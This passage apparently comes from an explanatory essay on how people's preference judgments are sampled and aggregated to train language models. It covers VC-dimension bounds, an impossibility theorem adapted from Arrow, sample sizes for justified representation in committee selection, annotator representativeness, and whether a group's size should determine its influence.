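The theorem doesn't specify the constant c. With c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| VC dimension | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 5,300 | 166,000 |
| 10 | 7,600 | 33,000 | 990,000 |
| 100 | 99,000 | 424,000 | 12 million |
| 1,000 | 1.2 million | 5.2 million | 145 million |

Because c is unknown, only the growth in the number of judgments is informative. Multiplying the VC dimension by ten takes somewhat more than ten times as many judgments, and reducing the error from 5 points to 1 takes about thirty times as many. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra judgments. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε = 0.05, reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% takes 37% more.

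The bound has to cover all the allowed profiles at once because the mechanism chooses one after seeing the sample. For a single profile fixed in advance, a standard inequality shows that 738 judgments are enough to estimate its agreement with the population to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Now suppose a mechanism picks the best of 1,000 unrelated profiles, each of which agrees with the population exactly half the time. With 100 judgments, a typical profile's sample agreement is about 5 points too high or too low, and the best of the thousand will score about 66% by chance. With 2,120 judgments, all 1,000 estimates are within 5 points at once with 95% confidence, so the chosen profile's estimate is too. This calculation adds up the chance of failure for each profile, so it doesn't work when there are infinitely many. A finite VC dimension solves this by limiting how many different combinations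 of answers the profiles can give on a finite sample.

Classical VC theory assumes that each question has one right answer, so Qiu's proof adapts it to people who disagree by replacing every issue with two copies. If 60% of people prefer "plain" for a prompt and 40% prefer "emojis", one copy has the answer "plain" and 60% of the weight, and the other has the answer "emojis" and 40%. A profile must give the same answer to both copies, so the VC dimension stays the same and the classical theorem applies.

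For language models, the bound requires far more data than developers have. A reward model that takes a weighted sum of 4,096 fixed features has a VC dimension of at most 4,096. For an error of 5 points, the formula then gives about 23 million judgments, again with c = 1. If training adjusts the whole network, the VC dimension can be in the billions. The theorem covers the worst possible population and mix of prompts, so smaller datasets may still be enough in practice.

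Blair and colleagues show that such bounds can far exceed the number of samples needed in simulations. They prove a bound with explicit constants for finding the interval of statements with the most approvals minus disapprovals when every voter's approvals are known. With 100 voters and the precision used in their experiments, this bound requires about 113 billion sampled statements. Their simulations began with about 138,000 statements, and in most cases far fewer than that were enough to find a nearly optimal interval. Leaving out some voters, however, quickly made the results worse.

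### Majority vote and other scoring rules

Qiu's majority vote mechanism picks the allowed profile with the highest agreement in the sample. If the sample is large enough for the theorem to apply, this profile's agreement in the population is within 2ε of the best possible. The bound is 2ε because sampling error can overstate the chosen profile's agreement by up to ε and understate the best profile's by up to ε.

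The mechanism doesn't always follow the majority on each issue. Suppose 80% of people accept a blunt reply, 40% accept a moderate one and 70% accept a gentle one, and the three issues matter equally. Following all three majorities would give an agreement of 70%, but no interval contains the blunt and gentle replies without the moderate one. The best allowed profile includes all three replies, which gives an agreement of 63% but goes against the judgment of the 60% who reject the moderate reply.

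With more than two outcomes, a person's ranking can partly match the collective one. Qiu therefore uses a scoring rule s, which assigns a number to each pair of rankings, for example based on how similar they are. The mechanism picks the allowed profile with the highest average score on the sample.

The VC dimension applies only to yes-or-no answers, so the theorem for scoring rules uses Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, we give each of the m pairs in the sample a random sign σ, either +1 or −1, and look for the allowed profile C whose scores follow the signs most closely. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average result over all possible signs:

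R = average over σ of [ max over C of (1/m) · Σ σₖ · s(oₖ, C(iₖ)) ],

where oₖ is the sampled person's ranking on issue iₖ. Profiles that can follow random signs can also follow the accidents of a sample. Suppose a match scores +1 and a mismatch −1. If every profile is allowed and each issue appears once, some profile follows any set of signs perfectly and R is 1. If only one profile is allowed, the signs cancel out on average and R is 0.

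The profile chosen by a scoring rule is within 2ε of the best possible population score if R is at most ε/c and the sample has at least (c/ε²) · ln(1/δ) pairs. For a finite number of issues I, Qiu derives a simpler condition, a sample of at least

(c/ε²) · (I · N · ln N + ln(1/δ)).

For 1,000 prompts with four responses each, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, this is about 2.2 million judgments, or 2,200 per prompt. A developer could run a separate opinion poll on every prompt for about the same effort. The number is this large because the condition allows every combination of rankings, so answers to one prompt provide no information about another. If the issues are related, R can be much smaller.

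### An impossibility theorem for samples

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining complete rankings satisfies the axioms of Pareto efficiency, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship all at once. Qiu adapts these axioms to mechanisms that use only a sample of judgments. Since any sample can be misleading, each adapted axiom requires the right result with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows.

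- Pareto efficiency: if two allowed profiles differ only in the order of two outcomes of one issue, and everyone prefers the same order, the mechanism does not choose the profile with the other order.
- Independence: the collective order of two outcomes depends only on how the population splits between those two.
- Convergence: unless the population splits exactly 50/50 between two outcomes, the mechanism settles on one order for them.

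Pareto efficiency compares whole profiles because the issues are linked. Everyone may want a particular answer to each of two questions, even though no allowed profile combines those answers. Convergence is a new requirement in the sampled setting. Without it, a mechanism could give different results on different samples, however large the samples were. Convergence doesn't require the mechanism to settle on the order that the majority prefers.

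Qiu proves that no mechanism satisfies all three axioms when issues have at least three outcomes and every profile is allowed. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks and gives everyone in a block the same ranking. No two outcomes can then tie, so convergence makes the mechanism behave like a fixed voting rule in which each block is one voter. This rule has no dictator, because the blocks are equally likely to be sampled. By Arrow's theorem, no such rule exists.

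With more than two responses, reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula violate independence, because their scores follow the Borda count. In the earlier example with three options, "a few emojis" beats "no emojis" by 140 points to 120. If the 40% who like emojis moved "many emojis" from second to last place, "no emojis" would win by 160 to 140, even though people would still prefer "no emojis" to "a few emojis" by 60% to 40%.

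### Privileged orderings and the jury

When some profiles are not allowed, whether the axioms conflict depends on which profiles remain. Qiu calls the ordering "u above v" privileged on an issue if, whenever an allowed profile ranks v above u, swapping the two produces another allowed profile. We can draw an arrow from u to v for each privileged ordering and look for cycles.

Qiu illustrates this with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for three defendants. Two face burglary charges, one over $5,000 and the other over $50,000, and the third is charged with fraud. The jury thinks it unfair to punish the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one. In the smaller case, moving a more lenient outcome up the ranking can never break this rule, so the arrows run from acquittal to community service and from community service to prison. In the larger case they run the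 other way. The fraud case is unrelated to the burglaries, so the jury can rank its outcomes in any order. Its arrows run both ways between every pair of outcomes, which creates a cycle of three.

A default outcome can also create arrows. If the defendant in the larger burglary received community service at an earlier trial, the jury may always be willing to return to that sentence. This adds an arrow from community service to prison. The arrows between those two outcomes now run both ways, but a conflict requires more than two outcomes.

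Qiu's second impossibility theorem is that no mechanism satisfies all of Pareto efficiency, independence and convergence if any issue has a cycle of at least three outcomes. Independence and convergence now apply only to pairs of outcomes for which both orders are privileged. In the example, the jury's freedom in the fraud case is enough to make the axioms incompatible.

The proof starts with three outcomes u, v and w from a cycle. Arrows can be chained, so every order of the three is privileged. Suppose two thirds of the population prefer u to v, the rest prefer v to u, and the mechanism settles on u above v. Pareto efficiency and independence then imply that any two thirds of the population can decide the order of every pair among the three outcomes. Now consider a population with these rankings:

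| Share of population | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2/9 | u, v, w |
| 4/9 | w, u, v |
| 3/9 | v, w, u |

The first two groups make up two thirds of the population, so u must rank above v. Wherever w is placed, either u is above w or w is above v. Only 2/9 of the population prefer u to w, and only 4/9 prefer w to v, so in either case a group smaller than half has prevailed against everyone else. By the same argument as before, that group can decide every pair. But another group of the same size would have the same power and could want the opposite, which is a contradiction. If the mechanism had ranked v above u, one third of the population would have had this power from the start.

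Without such cycles, the axioms can be compatible. For any pattern of arrows with no cycle of three or more outcomes, Qiu constructs both a set of allowed profiles that includes those arrows and a mechanism that satisfies all three axioms. The construction fixes the order of most outcomes in advance and holds majority votes on the rest. It is an open question whether a mechanism that satisfies the axioms exists for every set of allowed profiles without such cycles.

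Comparisons of two responses cannot form a cycle of three, so the theorem does not apply to them. It applies to a prompt with four responses if the model can learn to rank them in any order, regardless of what it does on other prompts. Qiu suggests that a language model's existing tendencies, such as giving default answers and treating similar cases alike, may restrict its rankings much as the jury's rules do, but cautions that these tendencies are less clear-cut than rules.

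### Whom the collective profile represents

Qiu's theorem for majority vote guarantees that the decision based on a sample agrees with the population almost as often as any allowed decision could. This differs from the everyday sense of "representative", in which an assembly includes members of minorities.

In the 60/40 split over emojis, always choosing plain text gives a population agreement of 60%, the highest possible, although the 40% never get what they want. A larger sample only makes this result more certain. The mechanism can't distinguish this fixed minority from one whose members change, because its sample doesn't identify individuals.

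When ε is small, a guarantee of this kind can even rule out proportionality. If the 40% decided a share x of the prompts, population agreement would be 0.6 − 0.2x, so a mechanism within 2ε of the maximum must keep x at or below 10ε. At ε = 0.01, the minority can have at most 10% of the decisions. A proportional 40% share requires ε to be at least 0.04.

The maximum comes from Qiu's choice of objective. The first theorem, about the accuracy of sample agreement, holds for every allowed profile, including one that gives the minority 40% of the prompts. It doesn't determine which profile a developer should choose.

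Qiu's version of non-dictatorship doesn't help the minority either, because it places no limit on what a majority can impose. It requires only that no group smaller than half the population can force both possible orders of two outcomes. For at least one of the orders, some set of preferences among everyone else must lead the mechanism to choose the opposite. Every mechanism in the framework satisfies this automatically, because another group of the same size would have the same power.

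High average agreement is easier to defend when there is a correct answer. Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments*, assume that each person follows a distorted version of one correct rule, and that on average these versions are closer to the correct rule than to any other. With enough sampled judgments, the rule that matches the most of them is the correct one with high probability. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. One judgment per person is enough if there are enough people. If the distortions are small, fewer people can each give more judgments instead.

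Zhang and Conitzer acknowledge that a correct rule may be only a useful fiction in moral questions. Qiu uses the same procedure, a majority vote that chooses whatever matches the most judgments, but does not assume that a correct rule exists. Without that assumption, the judgments of a 40% minority with different values are not errors that a larger sample should average away.

Other objectives need different data. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that a person's benefit from a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, with weights that vary from person to person. They prove that one comparison from each randomly chosen person is enough to find the response with the highest average benefit. The number of people needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the required precision.

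But those comparisons can't show how unequally the benefit is spread. If half the population has exactly the opposite weights from the other half, every comparison splits people 50/50, regardless of which feature they disagree about. Ge and colleagues show that two comparisons from each person are enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. One comparison per person is also enough if people are asked whether they strongly prefer a response, for almost any definition of "strongly".

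These results rely on strong assumptions. Everyone's weights must have the same overall size, so nobody has more at stake in general than anyone else. This assumption makes it possible to recover average benefit from comparisons, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proved can't always be done. The developer must also be able to find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. With less structure, checking whether a group has a claim can take many more comparisons per person, as the leaderboard examples showed.

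A developer could also abandon averages. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies how many questions it takes to find a lottery over options that meets every stakeholder's own threshold of acceptability. Such a lottery would protect even the smallest minority, but one may not exist if the thresholds conflict.

### New people and new prompts

Qiu's bound assumes a new person for every judgment, while real annotators judge many prompts. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, prove a bound for N people who each judge the same M prompts. Their model predicts a person's choices from a description of that person, so it doesn't make one collective decision for everybody. AI predictions replace some of the human judgments in training. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, for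 new people and new prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, it is at most the sum of four terms:

- the average error in the training labels
- the Rademacher complexity of the possible models
- √((1/N + 1/M) · ln(2/δ))
- how far training falls short of fitting the labels.

The third term shows why counting judgments can be misleading. At δ = 0.05, the term is 0.09 when a thousand people each judge a thousand prompts and 0.19 when a hundred people each judge 10,000, although both provide a million judgments. With 115 people it can't fall below 0.18, however many prompts they judge. The absolute values are uninformative because the constant is unknown, but the comparison shows that more prompts can't make up for having too few people.

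The bound assumes that people and prompts are independent random samples, which paid annotators and developers' prompts rarely are. It also limits only the average error. Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average label accuracy can leave a group's accuracy arbitrarily low, even when the budget for human judgments is enough to cover that group completely and meet the other group's minimum. If the budget allows, maximizing a weighted average with suitable group weights can meet every group's minimum. Their training experiments used synthetic people whose preferences came from a model, so the results don't show how well a human sample represents a human population.

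Learning theory does not require a majority decision as the target. If a model predicts the judgments of people it knows nothing about, its expected squared error is lowest when the predicted probability of a judgment equals the share of the population that makes it, so the best prediction on a 60/40 split is 60%. Cross-entropy, which Jo used to train a model on survey percentages, has the same property. As shown earlier, later optimisation can still turn a predicted 60% into a policy that always chooses the majority's judgment.

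Jo's study of distributional alignment (matching a model's answers to the spread of human answers) measures generalisation directly instead of proving a bound. Jo trained the model on 70% of the 1,506 survey questions. Its average distance from the public's answers was 0.12 on those questions and 0.13 on new ones. The gap was only 0.01 even though the model had a billion parameters, which would have made a bound based on its VC dimension useless.

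The gap was larger for open-ended questions from *Family Feud*. Jo trained on 10% of the 8,714 questions. The average distance was 0.60 on the training questions and 0.67 on new ones, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

Jo also trained the model on one survey topic at a time and tested it on seven others. In almost every case, training on one topic brought the model's answers on another closer to the public's. The largest gains came between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. A dataset that omits a topic may therefore still teach a model something about it, though how much depends on the topics the dataset covers. These experiments tested generalisation to new questions. They did not test how many people a developer must ask, because the survey percentages already summarized many people's answers.

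## How many people must be sampled to guarantee a group its seat

A sample large enough to measure average agreement accurately can still be too small to show whether a particular group has reached its quota. Kehne studies how many approval ballots a developer needs for that. The developer draws t people at random from the population, each person says whether they approve of each of the m options, and a voting rule picks a committee of k options from these ballots alone. The rule satisfies JR with failure probability δ if, for every possible population, the committee satisfies JR for the whole population with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw. With δ = 0.05, at most one draw in twenty may lead to a committee that violates JR.

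### A gap of less than one percentage point

With ten seats, a group can claim a seat under the Hare quota if it makes up 10% of the population. But a group of exactly that size will make up less than 10% of a sample about half the time. A rule that applied the 10% threshold to the sample could then leave the group out.

Applying the lower Droop threshold, 1/11 or about 9.1%, to the sample leaves a margin for sampling error. The greedy rule always meets this threshold, by the same counting argument as before, because the ten groups it sets aside and an eleventh left over can't all be larger than 1/11 of the sample. The greedy rule can therefore violate JR for the population only if a group's share of the sample is at least 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110 below its true share.

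Such small differences take many people to detect. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, measuring one group's share to within half the gap with 95% confidence takes

ln(2/0.05) / (2 × (1/220)²) ≈ 89,000 people.

This calculation illustrates the difficulty and is not Kehne's theorem. It overestimates the sample needed for a single group, since the usual normal approximation gives about 17,000 people for a share near 10%. A rule may need more than that, though, because it has to be right about every group at once and picks the committee using the same ballots.

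A fuller calculation allows for this by applying Hoeffding's inequality to every combination of a ten-seat committee and a response outside it. With 50 responses, there are about 411 billion such combinations. Adding up the chances of error shows that 180,000 people are enough for the greedy rule to satisfy JR with 95% probability. The same method gives 9,600 people for five seats and 3.3 million for twenty.

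With fewer people sampled, the same calculation guarantees a seat only to larger groups. The first four sample sizes below are those of Sana and colleagues' panel, PRISM, Community Alignment and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. The results are hypothetical because they assume that each sample was random and that everyone in it marked the same 50 responses.

| People sampled | Smallest protected group, five seats | Smallest protected group, ten seats |
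|---|---|---|
| 145 | 44% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 25% | 19% |
| 3,603 | 22% | 16% |
| 23,404 | 19% | 12% |
| 180,000 | 17% | 10% |

Smaller groups may still get a seat, but this calculation doesn't guarantee it.

### How fast the requirement grows

Kehne's theorems give the growth in the number of ballots needed, ignoring constants and powers of log k. For the sampled versions of the greedy rule and PAV, the number grows roughly as k⁵ · log m. The gap between the two quotas is about 1/k², and the sample needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, which accounts for k⁴. The remaining factor, k · log m, comes from the roughly m^k committees that the rule chooses among. Improving a committee by single swaps, with new ballots for each swap, takes about k⁶ · log m ballots. Kehne gives no bounds for Phragmén's rule or Equal Shares. Their later choices depend on each voter's load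 or remaining money, which can only be estimated from a sample.

Because m, the number of options, appears only inside a logarithm, a longer list of options requires sampling few extra people. Going from 50 options to 5 million multiplies log m by about four. Even if the options were all possible answers of 100 tokens (word fragments), with 100,000 choices for each token, log m would be only about 290 times as large as for 50 options. The obstacle would be that nobody could mark a ballot with that many answers.

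Kehne also presents a new rule that needs only about k⁴ · log m ballots and satisfies EJR+. It has two stages:

1. Find the committee with the highest PAV score on a first sample. Ignoring logarithms, this sample can be small enough to leave an error about √k times the final tolerance.
2. Improve the committee by exchanging several members at a time, with new ballots for each exchange. The first exchanges involve up to k^(1/4) members and must raise the score substantially. In later rounds, both the exchanges and the required gains shrink, until the rule is exchanging only one or two members.

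With 256 seats, for example, the rule would exchange up to four members at a time and then up to two. There are many large exchanges to compare, but rough estimates are enough because the gains must also be large. Smaller exchanges need more precise estimates, but there are fewer of them. Each round is also short, because a long series of improvements would add up to a larger exchange that the previous round had already ruled out. At the end, no single swap can raise the population's PAV score by 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the committee satisfies EJR+ by the earlier swap argument.

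The new rule is only a theoretical advance, because with the constants in Kehne's proof, choosing ten of 50 options would take about 55 billion ballots for the first stage alone. But the result does show that proportionality is easier to secure than coverage. A committee satisfies JR if the share of people it leaves without an approved option is within 1/k² of the smallest possible share. Kehne proves that finding a committee with coverage this close to the best possible takes about k⁵ · log m ballots in the worst case.

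### Eleven blocs for ten seats

In the worst case, any rule needs at least about k³ sampled ballots to satisfy JR with k seats. The proof uses blocs of nearly equal size. With ten seats, there are eleven blocs, each approving a different single option. One bloc makes up 10% of the population and the other ten make up 9% each. One option must be left out, and JR requires keeping the one that the 10% bloc approves.

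Kehne proves that the best rule for this case leaves out the option with the fewest supporters in the sample. With 1,000 ballots, the largest bloc has 100 supporters on average and the others have 90, and each count typically varies by nine or ten. By a normal approximation, the largest bloc comes last and is left out about 1.5% of the time. Leaving out an option at random, without using the ballots, would fail only 9% of the time, so the k³ bound applies only if the developer wants a failure probability on the order of 1/k² or less.

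For ten seats, this hard case requires far fewer ballots than the 180,000 calculated for the greedy rule. The true worst-case requirement could be anywhere in between, and Kehne sees no strong reason to think either k³ or k⁴ is the right growth rate. The lower bound also applies to rankings, because any committee that satisfies proportionality for solid coalitions also satisfies JR when only each person's first choice counts as approved.

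### Why the Droop version cannot be learned

Suppose ten blocs each make up 9.1% of the population, just above the Droop threshold of 9.0909…% for a ten-seat committee, and an eleventh makes up 9%. Only the committee that leaves out the smallest bloc's option satisfies the Droop version of JR, so the rule has to identify that bloc.

Now suppose the ten blocs make up 9.091% each and the eleventh 9.09%. There is still only one acceptable committee, but the difference in size is a hundred times smaller, so finding it takes about ten thousand times as many ballots. The blocs can be closer still, so no fixed number of ballots is enough to tell them apart in every population. The Hare version of JR avoids this problem because a claim requires 10%, so leaving out any of these blocs is acceptable.

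### Checking a committee that already exists

An auditor may want to use a sample to check a slate that a developer chose in another way, perhaps by having a language model write it. Kehne shows that no fixed number of ballots is always enough for this, even for the Hare version of JR or a version with a higher quota. The supporters of a rejected option who approve of nothing on the slate might make up exactly 10% of the population or 9.999%, and a sample of fixed size can't reliably distinguish the two. A rule that chooses a slate can stay away from the threshold, but an auditor has to judge the slate as it is.

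An auditor can still settle clear cases. With ten seats and 50 options, about 162,000 new ballots are enough to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a committee that satisfies the Droop version from one that violates the Hare version. A smaller sample is enough if the committee passes by a wide margin. With 2,000 new ballots, the auditor can be 95% confident that no unrepresented group's share of the population is more than 4.1 percentage points above its share of the sample, so the committee passes the Hare version if every such group makes up less than 5.9% of the sample. The ballots have to be new because a committee may represent the sample used to choose it better than it represents the population.

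### Populations that need fewer ballots

Kehne identifies three situations in which the number of ballots grows only as k², apart from logarithms.

- **A higher quota.** A developer may protect only groups that exceed the Hare quota by a fixed percentage. With ten seats and a quota of 12% instead of 10%, the calculation for the greedy rule gives about 18,000 people instead of 180,000.
- **A popular option.** Suppose 30% of people approve the same response. After it takes one of the ten seats, nine are left for the remaining 70%. A committee can then ensure that no unrepresented group with a shared option exceeds a tenth of those people, or 7% of the population. This is three points below the 10% needed for a claim, instead of 0.9.
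- **High coverage.** Suppose some committee of ten leaves only 4% of people without an approved option. The rule then only has to find a committee that leaves fewer than 9% without one, because a group of 10% can't fit into the remainder.

The second situation is plausible in preference data, since many people may accept the same bland answer. Kehne also shows that populations needing more than about k³ ballots must resemble the example with eleven blocs, in that some committee's members have almost separate groups of supporters of nearly equal size. With 100 seats, each member would need at least 0.9% of the population to approve that member and nobody else on the committee, and at most 10% of people could approve two or more members.

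### Tests on city budgets

Kehne tested the rules on five participatory budgeting elections, in which residents of Warsaw and Amsterdam voted on local projects. The experiments treated each project as a candidate and ignored its cost. In three of the elections, choosing the projects with the most votes had trouble satisfying the axioms. In the other two, a random committee was very unlikely to satisfy them.

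For each election, Kehne drew 500 samples of each size from 10 to 250 ballots, in steps of ten. Kehne used five rules to choose committees of up to 30 projects from each sample, then checked the committees against all the ballots. The detailed results use the committee size that looked hardest for each election. These sizes ranged from 8 to 28 seats, and the elections had 53 to 97 projects.

As the samples grew, the rules proven to satisfy an axiom on full ballots improved at similar rates, and much faster than the theorems suggest, even the theorems for easier situations. The calculation for a single group, for example, gives a sample of about 180,000 people for a Warsaw election with 53 projects and 12 seats. The version of PAV that fills one seat at a time was often indistinguishable from full PAV, though it has no such guarantee. Equal Shares often needed more ballots than PAV. Maximizing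 coverage did surprisingly badly on EJR+, in many cases worse than choosing the most popular projects.

Samples of a few hundred people may therefore be useful even when no theorem guarantees a good result. But a developer can't tell from these tests how many ballots a new set of responses would need. Kehne chose the elections by hand, and cautions that they may still have been too easy to reveal differences between good rules and better ones. Each test also treated the people who had voted as the whole population, so the results don't show how well voters represented other residents.

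### When each person judges only a few options

Kehne's ballots cover every option, which is unrealistic for long lists. On Polis, a website where participants agree or disagree with one another's comments, a discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan collected 197 comments, and the average participant voted on about eleven. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) ask what a platform can guarantee when each person sees only a few of the comments.

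They show that it matters whether the platform fixes these selections in advance. Suppose it wants to display two comments and each person votes on two. Half the population approves only comment A, and the other half approves only B and C. JR requires A, because half the population is a full quota and A's supporters approve nothing else. But all three comments have 50% approval, so the platform can't tell them apart unless some people vote on two of the three. The list of 197 comments contains 19,306 pairs, and the platform doesn't know which ones matter.

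With larger committees, the pattern may appear only in larger combinations of comments. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some committee sizes, any method that decides in advance which comments to show people needs a number of people that grows at least as fast as m¹¹, where m is the number of comments. At that rate, doubling the number of comments would multiply the number of people needed by about 2,000.

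Choosing the selections as votes come in avoids this explosion. The method keeps a provisional committee, shows each new person the whole committee and some other comments, and uses the answers to estimate which swap would most improve the PAV score. With 197 comments, five seats and 20 votes per person, 13 selections cover every comment outside the committee. The method secures EJR with about m · k⁶ people, ignoring logarithms, or m · k³ if the quota is somewhat higher. The number of people needed grows with m instead of log m because each person judges only a few of the outside comments.

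Halpern and colleagues also tested a version that reuses earlier votes and shows promising comments more often. The tests used 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters each. Each voter judged 20 comments, and the method chose committees of five, seven or ten comments. In 83% of runs, the committee met a condition that guarantees EJR. In the rest, it protected groups at least a third larger than the quota. Picking the most approved comments failed the same condition in 38% of cases, even with everyone's full votes. However, most of the full votes were predictions by a statistical model, which may have made people look more alike than they are.

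A further test used Reddit votes from one left-leaning and one right-leaning forum, with each of 608 voters judging 20 of 2,135 comments. With complete votes, picking the ten most approved comments left about a quarter of voters liking at most one of them. PAV reduced this share to under a tenth, and the method for incomplete votes produced a similar pattern.

A developer collecting new judgments could use such a method if the software can choose which responses each annotator sees. Such a method can't be applied to a finished dataset, and neither can the leaderboard method of Haghtalab and colleagues.

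### Sampling when distance replaces approval

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) studies samples of people who have a measurable distance from each option. A committee fails the paper's test if a full quota of people are all closer to the same outside option than to any committee member. As with local stability, cycles can make every committee fail, so the paper counts an outside option only if it is closer for everyone in the group by more than a given factor. A committee that passes always exists for a factor of 1 + √2, about 2.41. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2026) shows that no factor below 2.1508 works for every population.

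To find such a committee, Chen and colleagues grow circles around all the options at the same speed. When a circle contains a full quota of unassigned people, its option joins the committee and those people are assigned to it. The circles around chosen options keep growing, and any unassigned people they reach are assigned to those options too.

When run on a random sample of about (k³/ε²) · log(m/δ) people, the method protects groups whose size is at least 1 + ε times the quota. The proof checks every combination of a committee and an outside option, as in the calculation for the greedy rule. With ten seats, 50 options and a quota raised from 10% to 12%, the sample needs about 37,000 people, roughly twice as many as for JR. It needs more because the committee in this theorem meets only the 10% quota in the sample, which leaves a margin of two points, while the greedy rule can use a 9.1%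 threshold, which leaves 2.9. A larger sample can't correct a poor distance measure.

### When annotators are not a random sample

All these results require a random sample of the population. Suppose a group makes up 12% of a model's users but only 6% of its potential annotators, and its members agree on a response that nobody else approves. With ten seats, the group should get one. But if the sample is drawn from the annotators, the group's share of the ballots approaches 6% as the sample grows, so the group becomes less likely to qualify for a seat.

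Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to check for such gaps. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found little about how the companies selected and trained annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might have affected their judgments. Chalkidis also found that developers increasingly use AI-generated judgments, which aren't a sample of any human population.

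Public datasets reveal more, but few are representative, which Coyne attributes to the cost of annotation and the reliance on crowdworkers. PRISM is one of the more diverse datasets, yet Sana and colleagues could include at most 145 of its 1,394 annotators in their matched US panel, and only 56 of those 145 were based in the United States. Using this panel alone also cut the training data from 57,750 comparisons to 5,737.

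The choice of annotators can change what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on contrasting groups, such as liberals and conservatives, later differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness, as scored by another AI model. But people within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel that matches the population's share of women or conservatives can therefore still misrepresent their preferences.

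Developers can instead keep all the annotators and give more weight to those from underrepresented groups. Sana and colleagues weighted each annotator by their chance of being selected for a matched panel. In pairwise comparisons, the resulting model beat one trained on unweighted data 52% of the time, while a model trained on the panel alone beat it 62% of the time. Weighting can't add the views of people who are missing from the data. If only the most technically confident older people sign up to annotate, tripling their weight increases older people's share of the data but doesn't add the views of other older people.

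Weighting also requires knowing each group's true size. A census gives the share of people over 60, but not the share who like emojis or want uncertainty stated in answers, and justified representation protects groups defined by such preferences. To estimate the size of these groups, a developer would have to sample people at random and persuade most of them to take part.

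## Should a group's size determine its influence on a model?

A good random sample can show that 40% of people like emojis. Whether they should therefore get 40% of a model's answers is a moral question, and the case for saying yes depends on four premises:

1. Annotators who disagree have different values, and none of them is making a mistake.
2. Their judgments have authority, so a developer should follow them even when it would have chosen differently.
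3. A group's claim grows with the number of people in it.
4. A share of the outcomes satisfies the claim better than a compromise or a majority decision would.

If one of these premises is false for some kind of prompt, the argument fails for that kind of prompt. A developer might still use a proportional rule for another reason, such as keeping more customers, but no group could call it unjust if the developer stopped using the rule.

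### Mistakes and matters of taste

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe, and annotators compare a plain answer that gives the wrong dose with a correct one full of emojis. Seventy percent choose the correct answer. The other 30% choose the plain one, some because they dislike emojis and some because they believe the wrong dose. A proportional rule would give this group a claim to 30% of such decisions, so users would get the wrong dose. Asking everyone twice helps to separate firm opinions from wavering ones, but it doesn't solve this problem, because people can firmly believe a wrong dose.

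Coyne recommends asking about accuracy, tone and offensiveness separately, with different annotators and different ways of combining their answers. Developers often ask about everything at once. Annotators for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022, had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and helpfulness alone covers both correctness and length.

Once accuracy has its own score, a voting rule can use it. In *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities*, Boehmer, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each option a quality score of up to 1 that doesn't depend on the votes. Ordinary justified representation ignores these scores, which can greatly reduce the total quality of the chosen options. Suppose five groups of twenty annotators choose five responses. One group approves five responses that each score 1, while each of the other groups approves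 a single response of its own that scores close to 0. Choosing the first group's five responses would give a total quality of 5, but justified representation requires a response for every group, which brings the total down to just above 1.

Boehmer and colleagues propose "reciprocal" axioms, under which a group needs more members to claim a seat for a worse response. A seat for a response with a score of h requires 1/h quotas of supporters instead of one. In the running example with 100 annotators and five seats, the forty b supporters can claim two seats if the b's score 1. If the b's score 0.5, each seat requires forty annotators, so the group can claim only one. At 0.4, each seat requires fifty, so the group can claim none. Even a unanimous population could not claim a seat for a response that scores below 0.2. One version of these axioms is sometimes impossible to satisfy, but the others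 always allow a committee with at least three quarters of the highest possible total quality.

Other axioms in the paper protect groups from getting only the worst responses they approve. Under the value-based version of JR, a group with one quota must get approved responses whose scores add up to at least the score of the best response its members share. Two half-accurate answers can then replace an accurate one, which makes no sense when the answer is a dose. The threshold-based version requires a single approved response with a score at least as high as that of the group's best shared one.

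The scores come from outside the vote, so whoever sets them can reduce a group's share. If assessors consider emojis unprofessional and give every response with emojis a 0.5, the emoji lovers lose half their seats because of their taste. Quality scores therefore help most where assessors can judge a response without relying on their own preferences, as with doses and dates, and much less with humour or tact.

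### Who gave the annotators authority?

That a disagreement is about values doesn't necessarily mean annotators should settle it. In Coyne's extension model, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases that the developer has no time to consider. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with their judgments. Annotators hired on these terms are supposed to predict what the developer wants, so a minority among them can't demand a share of the outcome.

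In the evidence model, annotators inform the developer about a fact or about their community's views. Coyne argues that when the question is what a community finds offensive, developers should keep the percentages instead of reducing them to a yes or no. This is a reason to record a 60/40 split accurately, but developers don't have to divide the model's answers 60 to 40, just as a government doesn't have to divide its decisions in proportion to an opinion poll.

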